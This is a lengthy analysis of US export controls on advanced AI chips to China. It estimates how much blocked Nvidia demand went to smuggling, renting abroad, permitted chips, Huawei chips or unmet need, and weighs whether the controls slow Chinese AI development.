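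Other high numbers are harder to assess. Tom's Hardware reports an allegation that one former Megaspeed executive arranged the smuggling of about 240,000 chips, nearly five times Epoch AI's upper estimate for the whole company. Prosecutors have not charged anyone at Megaspeed. Fernholz writes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI estimated about two million chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's own report, which is the safer source, gives 466,000, with an upper limit of 1.1 million.

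Nvidia's public position is at the other extreme. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm found 32 B300s on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Nvidia responded that recent court cases showed diversion of "less than one half of one percent", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia didn't say what the percentage was a share of, but in the same statement it mentioned tens of millions of chips in service in approved countries.

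Nvidia's figure of half of one percent, applied to 20 million chips, gives 100,000. This is close to the 107,000 chips on Epoch AI's list of cases after excluding the Megaspeed case, which no court has considered. If investigators have found a quarter of all smuggled chips, 100,000 known chips would mean a total of 400,000, not far below Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. Nvidia and Epoch AI may therefore largely agree about the number of detected chips, but Nvidia's percentage leaves out the undetected ones.

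## Where the blocked demand went

The displacement share is easiest to estimate by comparing the periods just before and after a rule change, because the buyers and their needs are much the same in both. The United States banned the H20 in April 2025, allowed the H200 that December and restricted remote access in November 2026. None of these changes shows the effect of the rule alone, because Beijing, Nvidia and buyers anticipating the rules all changed their behaviour at about the same time.

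### The H20 ban of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell H20s in China. In its results for the quarter to 27 April, NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the licence requirement and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It also forecast that the requirement would cost it about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of banned chips entered China in roughly those three months. Dividing $1 billion by $8 billion gives a displacement share of 12.5%.

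The $8 billion is a forecast of sales that never happened, but it probably reflects real orders. *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025) cites a report by The Information that Chinese companies ordered more than $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. That is close to the $15.1 billion total for the H20s Nvidia sold, the H20s it couldn't ship and the H20 sales it expected to lose. Shilov thinks buyers were rushing to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect in May. If so, some of the $8 billion was for chips they wouldn't have needed until later. If ordinary demand was nearer the $4.6 billion Nvidia sold in the previous quarter, the displacement share rises to 22%.

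The $1 billion is harder to interpret, partly because it is measured at Chinese resale prices. These were then about 50% above American prices for a B200 server, so the same goods would have cost about $670 million in the United States. Some of them would also have reached China without the H20 ban, since smugglers were bringing in B200s, H100s and H200s, all of which the United States had banned earlier. Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May, a month after the H20 ban, according to *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (Singh, 2025). But Nvidia had only been shipping Blackwell chips since December, so B200s might have appeared in China that spring anyway.

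Epoch AI believes the H20 ban encouraged smuggling, but it estimates that 169,000 chips were already smuggled in 2024, the year before the ban, or about 42,000 a quarter. At $25,000 each, a quarter's chips would be worth just over $1 billion, which is close to the Financial Times' figure for smuggling after the ban. Smuggling may have barely risen, but it seems more likely that the Financial Times found only part of it, because its reporters relied on contracts, company filings and people willing to talk, and gave their figure as a minimum.

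The table shows how much the displacement share depends on these assumptions. The assumption that reporters found a quarter of the trade comes from Epoch AI's middle value for detection, and the assumption that half of it would have happened anyway is purely illustrative.

| Assumption | Smuggled chips | Blocked H20 sales | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures as reported | $1.0bn | $8.0bn | 12.5% |
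| Add the $2.5bn that Nvidia couldn't ship in April | $1.0bn | $10.5bn | 10% |
| Use the previous quarter's H20 sales | $1.0bn | $4.6bn | 22% |
| Value the smuggled chips at American prices | $0.67bn | $8.0bn | 8% |
| Half of the smuggling would have happened anyway | $0.5bn | $8.0bn | 6% |
| Reporters found a quarter of the smuggling | $4.0bn | $8.0bn | 50% |
| Reporters found a quarter, half would have happened anyway, and American prices apply | $1.3bn | $8.0bn | 17% |

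One-eighth is a reasonable starting point, but anything from about 5% to 50% is defensible.

Dollars may also be the wrong unit, because a dollar bought much more processing capacity when spent on a smuggled B200 than on an H20. Epoch AI equates almost $18 billion of H20s with about 220,000 H100e, so $8 billion would have provided about 98,000 H100e, or some 700,000 chips. At the prices the Financial Times found, $1 billion would buy roughly 2,200 eight-chip B200 servers, or 41,000 H100e. On that basis, smugglers replaced 42% of the lost capacity. If they had brought in only H100s, at $35,000 each, they would have replaced 29%.

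But Chinese companies bought H20s mainly for running models, which an H20 does far better than its H100e figure suggests. The 2,200 servers would have held fewer than 18,000 chips. Even if each chip could do the work of four H20s, they would have replaced only about a tenth of the 700,000. Smuggled chips could therefore have largely met the needs of a developer training a large model, but not those of a company answering millions of users' questions.

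We can mostly only guess where the rest of the blocked demand went in those three months. According to Inc. Russia, the Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Chinese companies' stocks of Nvidia chips would last until early 2026. The companies were testing chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon, but moving code to Huawei's software took months and required help from Huawei's engineers, so few could have switched by July. Most companies probably used their stockpiled chips and waited. If the ban had outlasted their stocks, many more of them might have turned to smugglers.

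The end of the ban did not show whether smuggling would fall again, because political obstacles still held back legal H20 sales. US officials began reviewing licences in late July and soon granted some, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by 27 August, its finance chief Colette Kress said on *NVIDIA's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). She thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the politics allowed, but Beijing had in effect blocked the chip from around August. In September China's internet regulator also told technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules, according to Ngày Nay's *Đằng sau lệnh cấm chip Nvidia của Trung Quốc*.

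### The H200, allowed by Washington and held up by Beijing

In December 2025 the US decided to allow sales of the H200, a much better chip than Chinese companies had been offered before. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* reports that Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight, about 15% below the grey-market price. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million chips at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in all, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The chips they ordered had more computing capacity than all the AI chips in China at the time, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.9 million H100e. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so actual demand was lower than the orders, but it was clearly far larger than Nvidia's stock.

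Nvidia hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips to China by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). But in the week that Washington formally approved the sales, Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Other officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One source quoted in The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* called this "basically a ban for now". Makers of H200 parts stopped production within days, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026).

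Beijing then softened its position but let few chips in. At the end of January it approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. Almost four weeks later a senior US enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The first sizeable deliveries to the mainland came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, together about 5% of the number Beijing had approved in January.

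Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, but the city doesn't have enough data-centre capacity to power them. The 500,000 H200s Nvidia then had in stock would need about 625 megawatts, while all 47 of Hong Kong's data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Their combined computing capacity is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

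Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October, Kress said on a call in November, when she was briefly interim chief executive (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). At $27,000 each, that would be at most 89,000 chips, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many crossed into the mainland. On the same call, Kress announced that Nvidia was halting these shipments. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought the company wanted to reassure regulators after the revelations about Jensen Huang.

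For most of the year after December 2025, the main obstacle to getting an H200 in China was the Chinese government rather than the US ban. Since November 2026, Nvidia's halt on shipments has been a main obstacle too. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before the halt.

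Grey-market prices confirm that Beijing's limits mattered. In January, the H200 sold for 50% more than the official price. By the end of October, resellers were asking over 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, about three times as much as a year earlier and four times the planned official price. Few companies would pay that if they could freely import chips from the 600,000 in Hong Kong. US rules raised the premium indirectly, since companies that can't buy a B300 bid more for an H200. But China's import limits account for a large part of the premium, so attributing all Chinese grey-market buying in 2026 to US controls would overstate the displacement share.

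Some of these purchases may not involve chips sold in breach of the US ban. CNA's sources said that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. A dealer who smuggles a licensed H200 from a Hong Kong warehouse into the mainland is mainly evading Beijing's rules, though the buyer might not notice the difference.

Beijing wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, but it also wants Chinese developers to keep up with American ones, and most Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips. Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, writes that the August deliveries were meant to help leading developers train models, while Beijing steered companies towards Chinese chips for running the finished models. The Information reported in July that officials expected to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total.

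### Weaker chips that remain legal

Chinese companies have also ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500s, workstation cards that comply with US rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, or over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. The buyers want the cards mainly for running models, as the H20 was used before.

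Nvidia can't make nearly enough cards to fill these orders. One source said Nvidia had warned partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they ordered, and another said it could make no more than 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027. If the three companies get 5% to 10% of their orders, they will receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Neither government's restrictions directly cause this shortage, but the ban on better chips is a large part of why so many companies want a workstation card.

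### Renting in Southeast Asia

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls tightened and Chinese companies turned to renting abroad, according to National Law Review. ByteDance rented from DayOne and Bridge, two of the region's biggest data-centre borrowers, and Alibaba rented from Megaspeed. The social media company Xiaohongshu planned to use chips in Japan. According to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often securing the loans with contracts from customers, many of them Chinese.

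In a note quoted by Freedom Bunker, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI work for Chinese companies used 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts of computing equipment in Southeast Asia, 15% to 25% of the region's data-centre demand. An analyst at S&P Global Ratings equates the new rule's threshold of 12 million TPP with about one megawatt (Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*). At that rate, Goldman's estimate equals 380,000 to 570,000 H100e. If all the servers held B200s, which do more work per watt, it would equal 640,000 to 970,000 H100e.

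ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e rented abroad is a little higher, but it covers the whole world. Together these figures suggest that Chinese companies got about as much computing power by renting abroad as they did from smugglers, and perhaps considerably more. Renting was also easier for a large company, because it seemed to carry little legal risk and the machines were properly maintained.

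The restrictions did not displace some of this demand. ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China and would need data centres near them even if it could buy any chip. Nobody has measured how much of the computing power Chinese companies rented abroad served foreign customers, and how much they would otherwise have installed in China.

### What followed the remote-access rule

Within days of the 16 November rule, Dell, Supermicro and other server makers told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia had barred shipment of their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, with the 90-day deadline already running.

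Lenders also pulled back. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) lists a $480 million loan, now on hold, for chips that the Singapore company Aolani meant to rent to ByteDance, and a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge that banks are reviewing. One bank declined to underwrite a $372 million loan for a Malaysian data centre serving Alibaba, and at least one fund stayed out of a $300 million loan for chips in Thailand meant for Tencent. These deals would have supplied computing power from 2027 on, so Chinese developers have yet to feel most of the effect of the pullback.

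Chinese customers have cancelled or postponed reservations, and data centres are trying to rent the space to Americans. This has reduced rents, by an amount that depends on the contract. The Information reported that multiyear rates for some advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a Goldman Sachs note that Freedom Bunker quotes. An index from the start-up Liquid Compute fell by only 7%, from $7.72 an hour for a B300 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

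The two figures are compatible because the large falls seem to be concentrated in Southeast Asia, in the kind of long contracts that Chinese companies used to sign, while Liquid Compute tracks more than 200 companies in many countries. Its index had also begun falling in October, before the rule, and was still 58% higher than a year earlier. SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for small clusters by more than a quarter, but Anthropic reportedly returned 50,000 rented H200s around the same time, so Chinese cancellations may have had little to do with the cut.

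Rents fell in Southeast Asia and reportedly rose by nearly 10% in China, as we would expect if the rule shut Chinese customers out of foreign data centres and some of them looked for computing power at home. A worldwide fall in demand for AI chips would have lowered rents in both places. However, the Chinese figure comes from one reseller and covers less than three weeks.

Other things changed besides the rule. Nvidia's 51% quota for non-Chinese customers dated from earlier in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia was also dealing with the Megaspeed investigation, questions from the SEC and the temporary departure of its chief executive (Raj, 2026, *Why US SEC is probing Nvidia disclosures amid turmoil after Huang's exit*). CNBC found that sellers now refuse to supply cloud companies that rent even a single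 chip to Chinese customers, although the rule allows much more than that (Leon, *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*). Some of the disruption may therefore fade once suppliers know what they can safely sell.

Nvidia expects no loss of revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even if Nvidia lost orders on that scale, sales to the waiting customers could replace the revenue.

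Closing the rental route could also supply smugglers with more servers. Thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers now need new buyers, and an unusual number of used B300 systems have appeared for resale. Most will probably go to lawful buyers in the West. But these machines are already in Southeast Asia, their owners have debts to pay, and a dealer in Shenzhen will pay several times what they cost. If Goldman's 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts were all B200 servers, a tenth of those servers would hold 28,000 to 42,000 chips, compared with the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in all of 2025. There is no evidence yet that as many as a tenth have been diverted.

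### Chinese-made chips

The 2027 budgets of Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are the clearest sign of where the renters will go. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, in The Straits Times, cites four people who told Reuters that the companies are moving part of their planned spending on Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent and will buy more from its own chip unit, T-Head. None of the three has settled on an amount, and a company planning to replace rented chips with smuggled ones would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

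Here an American rule is pushing demand towards Chinese chips quite directly, whereas in earlier periods the push came largely from Beijing. Between August and December 2025 Washington was willing to license the H20, but Beijing told companies not to buy it. Chinese officials have also discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they can import American ones. Ngày Nay argues that Alibaba and Tencent would probably have kept buying from Nvidia if regulators hadn't intervened. The orders for 2 million H200s and 6 million workstation cards support that view, since companies placed them after years of official encouragement to buy Chinese chips.

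Still, Beijing might not have pressed so hard if Washington's policy had been steadier. Howard Yu, a professor at the business school IMD, thinks Chinese leaders concluded that relying on American technology had become riskier than developing their own. If he is right, the H20 ban cost Nvidia sales long after it ended, and some purchases that Beijing forced towards Huawei are a delayed effect of US controls. His explanation is plausible, but it gives no way to work out how many purchases to attribute to each government's policy.

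Supply limits how far Chinese companies can switch to Chinese-made chips. In August 2025, Chinese chipmakers planned to triple their output of AI chips in 2026, with three new factories making chips for Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, doubling its advanced production (Trend's *Čína zrýchľuje produkciu čipov pre umelú inteligenciu*). Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the year to mid-2026, according to IDC, which suggests that growth has been slower than planned.

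The only figure for Huawei's total capacity comes from an unconfirmed leaked transcript. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the transcript puts capacity at about 750,000 chips in 2026, and that DeepSeek received 16,000 of the 200,000 chips it wanted. If IDC's count of 572,000 for the first half of the year is right, Huawei had shipped about three-quarters of that capacity by the end of June. Either the transcript understates Huawei's capacity, IDC counts smaller chips as well, or Huawei was selling from stock.

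The supply of Chinese chips won't grow quickly, because SMIC can expand only slowly and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. Mint's *China's AI race* reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered the designers towards older processes. The rule has therefore reduced the number of Chinese chips that Chinese companies can get, even though it also increased demand for them.

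Chinese chips also replace Nvidia's better for running models than for training them. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, along with two hours of data from real use, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). That is good evidence that a leading developer can serve customers on Huawei chips. Training is harder, and DeepSeek's earlier attempts to train its R2 model on Huawei chips failed. Huawei's chips are thus a fairly close substitute for the H20s that Chinese companies lost access to, but they can't yet fully replace the B300s that some companies rented to train new models and have now lost.

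### Demand that nobody met

Three sets of orders give some idea of how much Chinese demand goes unmet. Nvidia has sold China at most about 5% of the H200s that companies ordered in late 2025. It may fill 5% to 10% of the orders for RTX PRO 5500 cards. If the leaked transcript is accurate, Huawei gave DeepSeek 8% of the chips it wanted. Adding up the missing chips could count the same demand more than once, because a company may have ordered all three products for the same data centre, expecting to get only a few of each. The percentages are also low partly because companies padded their orders.

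Spending plans are harder to exaggerate. Reuters' sources said that Chinese cloud companies' total investment in AI will probably slow. Tencent expects to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that the company may lower its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data centres. These companies would have little reason to cut back if they could replace everything they had planned to rent. A recent fall in AI shares may also have made them more cautious, so the rule may explain only some of the cuts.

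Developers describe the same shortage. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that without overseas computing power the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Moonshot has an interest in getting the rule relaxed, but its forecast suggests that part of the demand blocked in November will go unmet for at least several months, however much smuggling increases.

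The table gives the best available figure for each of the five options. The figures cover different periods and use different units, so they can't be added up or turned into shares of one total.

| Option | Best available figure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Buy smuggled chips | About one-eighth of blocked H20 sales by value, mid-2025; plausible range 5% to 50% | Low: a minimum found by reporters, divided by a company's forecast |
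| Rent abroad | 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts in Southeast Asia before the November 2026 rule, or roughly 0.4 to 1 million H100e | Low to moderate: one bank's estimate, roughly in line with ChinaTalk's; includes service to foreign users |
| Buy permitted American chips | $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in the quarter to October 2026 | High for the revenue; unclear how many chips entered the mainland |
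| Buy Chinese-made chips | 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of 2026 | Moderate: IDC's count, with no measure of computing capacity; many sales due to state pressure |
| Go without | About 1.9 million of the H200s ordered in late 2025 never sold | Very low: padded orders, and some buyers found other chips; Beijing's limits caused much of the shortfall |

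## Whether the controls are achieving their aims

People who agree about how many chips smugglers move into China can still disagree about whether the controls are working, because they want the controls to do different things. American officials have at various times wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, slow China's development of the most capable AI, keep a lead in total computing power, and protect the market position of American companies. A smuggled server seriously undermines some of these aims but hardly affects others.

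### One grey market, four aims

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, so smuggling hardly threatened the American lead in total computing power.

Smuggling matters more for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, because one developer can gather smuggled chips in one place. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A tenth of the smuggled capacity could do that much work in under two days. But V3 dates from 2024, the figure excludes experiments before the final run, and frontier models now need far more computing power.

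For the military aim, who gets the chips matters more than how many they get. C4ADS traced only 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, and one eight-chip server can run many finished models. The controls have failed to keep advanced chips from such organizations entirely, though they may be limiting these organizations to a few servers at a time from obscure dealers.

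Smuggling does little harm to Nvidia's market position. Nvidia earns its usual price on a chip that somebody later diverts, and the start-up that ends up with it keeps writing software for Nvidia's platform instead of Huawei's. Strict enforcement could damage Nvidia's position more than smuggling does.

No one has said how large a lead would be enough, either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be and getting no clear answer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, wants the lead to be "as large as possible", but no measurement could show that a policy with that goal had done enough.

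### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, as of the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world's total. The Chinese share had fallen over time, but the estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table adds both, using Epoch AI's figures for smuggling, ChinaTalk's for renting, and a world total of about 22 million H100e, implied by the 5% figure.

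| Chips counted as Chinese | H100e | Share of the world's total |
|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully or made in China | 1.2m | 5% |
| Plus smuggled chips, central estimate | 1.9m | 8% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.9m | 13% |
| The same, with the highest smuggling estimate | 3.8m | 17% |

Other methods give similar results. Epoch AI also used customs records to work out where chips went, and finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 large systems, gives the United States about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that the Chinese figures in such datasets are lower bounds, because they include only systems researchers could verify.

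The gap in new production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the estimated range. The comparison uses theoretical peak speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap larger.

The controls didn't cause all of this gap. American companies also had more money and began spending it earlier. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Chinese orders give a rough idea of how much smaller the gap might have been without the controls. If Nvidia had delivered all 2 million H200s that Chinese companies ordered in late 2025, the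 computing power inside China would have doubled to about 3.9 million H100e, or 18% of the world's total. That share could be too high, because the orders were padded, or too low, because without the controls these companies would also have been buying better chips since 2022. It still suggests that the restrictions kept a lot of computing power out of China, and that the United States would probably have been well ahead without them.

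### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese models in two ways, and the results can seem to contradict each other. Some compare scores on the same test. Others count the months since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now.

The gap between Chinese and US models, measured in months, has been fairly steady. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average, on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute tested skills useful in cyberattacks, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). It found that leading models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek's, were four to seven months behind, compared with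 six to ten through most of 2025.

Comparisons of scores have varied much more. Stanford's index found a gap of 2.7% in the spring. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the gap shrank from 15% early in the year to 3% in September. Two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best American model scored 65 on another index and the best Chinese one scored 47, a gap of 28%.

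| Date | What researchers compared | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | General index of many tests | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% | Caixin Global |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | Import AI |
| September 2026 | LiveBench scores | 3% | The Business Times |
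| November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 28% | Tom's Hardware |

The jump from 3% to 28% reflects differences in the tests more than changes in the models. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Both scores were near the top of the scale, so the gap had to be small, but DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis had also just added tests on which Chinese models do badly, such as one for how often a model invents facts. Anthropic had also released a much better model in the meantime.

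Estimates of the gap in months are therefore the better guide, although they cover only released models, and CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but that prediction assumes that American developers will stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

Opinion in Washington has shifted more than the measurements have. In mid-2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called a new Chinese model "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". Only weeks earlier, he had estimated the American lead at six to nine months (The Next Web, 2026).

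Chinese models are also gaining users abroad, mostly because they are cheap, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026). Revenue is easier to count than use, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their share of use must be larger. One leading Chinese model costs between a fifth and a seventh as much as its American rivals for the same amount of text. If the six companies earned all their AI revenue by selling text at a sixth of the American price, they would sell about 60% as much text as OpenAI and Anthropic. People who run a downloaded Chinese model on their own machines add to its use without paying its developer.

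### What would have happened without the controls

The tests measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones, but not how much of that gap the controls caused. For example, if Chinese models are seven months behind with the controls in place and would have been two months behind without them, the controls have more than tripled the American lead, but if they would have been seven months behind anyway, the controls have achieved nothing on this measure.

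The gap can also stay narrow for years after chips become scarce. DeepSeek's parent company had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. Nvidia then lawfully sold the A800 and H800 for about a year. CSIS reports that former officials knew by December 2022 that these chips defeated the purpose of the rules, but the government did not restrict them until October 2023. CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's success in early 2025 to that delay.

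Followers also need less computing power than leaders. Better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CSIS cites. At that rate, a developer that waits seven months can match a result with 53% of the original computing power. But a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power would be 25 months behind if it relied on better methods alone. Chinese developers have done much better than that, so they must have made up the difference in other ways, perhaps by devoting more of their chips to training, by distillation, or by renting computing power abroad.

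Economists usually estimate what would have happened without a rule by comparing companies it affects with similar companies it doesn't, and checking whether the two groups diverge once the rule takes effect. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, applied this method to American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover. Together they lost about $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profits, employment and bank lending fell. The economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with ones at home or in friendly countries.

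That is good evidence that controls cost American companies money, but it covers many kinds of technology and doesn't measure what happened to Chinese AI. A similar study of Chinese AI developers would be hard to do because the rules applied to all of them at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could compare developers that had large stocks of chips in October 2022 with those that had few. But the companies with stockpiles were also richer and more interested in AI, so they would probably have pulled ahead even without the controls.

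### The case that the controls work despite the leaks

In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, argues that the 2022 decision to block chip sales "now looks prescient". He writes that privileged access to chips is one important reason American companies lead the industry, and that China can't catch up by making its own because the United States also keeps it from buying the best chipmaking tools. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* likewise argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output.

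The best evidence for this view is the prices Chinese companies pay and what they tell investors. Grey-market buyers pay roughly four to five and a half times the American price for a B300 server. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that losing access to foreign computing power could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model, and added, "It sets everyone back in China". The next day, Alibaba's chief executive warned of a smaller expansion. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes an analyst who says DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Z.ai and Moonshot have also described delays.

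Executives have little reason to invent bad news for shareholders, although a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a late model. The timing of these warnings is a bigger problem for Miller's argument, because most came after the remote-access rule of November 2026. That rule closed a route that had supplied a fifth of Chinese companies' computing power by Miller's estimate, and about 30% according to an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research. Before then, a large Chinese developer could rent Nvidia's newest chips to train its models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that Moonshot most likely trained part of its K3 model that way in Thailand.

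So the evidence that the original controls reduced the number of chips in China is much stronger than the evidence that they slowed its best developers. The new rule could change that. Before it appeared, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power that Chinese companies could use abroad to grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase is nearly as much as all the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. If the rule holds and the gap between models widens in 2027, supporters of the controls will have better evidence, but they will still have to separate the rule's effect from that of the campaign against distillation, which began at about the same time.

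### The case that poor enforcement undermines them

Grunewald and Fist, whose 2025 CNAS study called countering smuggling a national security priority, think the controls are worth having but that the government has not enforced them well enough. CSIS similarly argues that the controls can still help the United States stay ahead if the government prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. But it expects both to be extremely difficult, and thinks export controls can at best slow China's efforts.

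Members of both parties in Congress now say much the same. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang in December that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports and reportedly silencing officials investigating Megaspeed, according to the transcript published by Hendrix. She cited press reports for the charge, which she has an obvious reason to make as a political opponent of the department.

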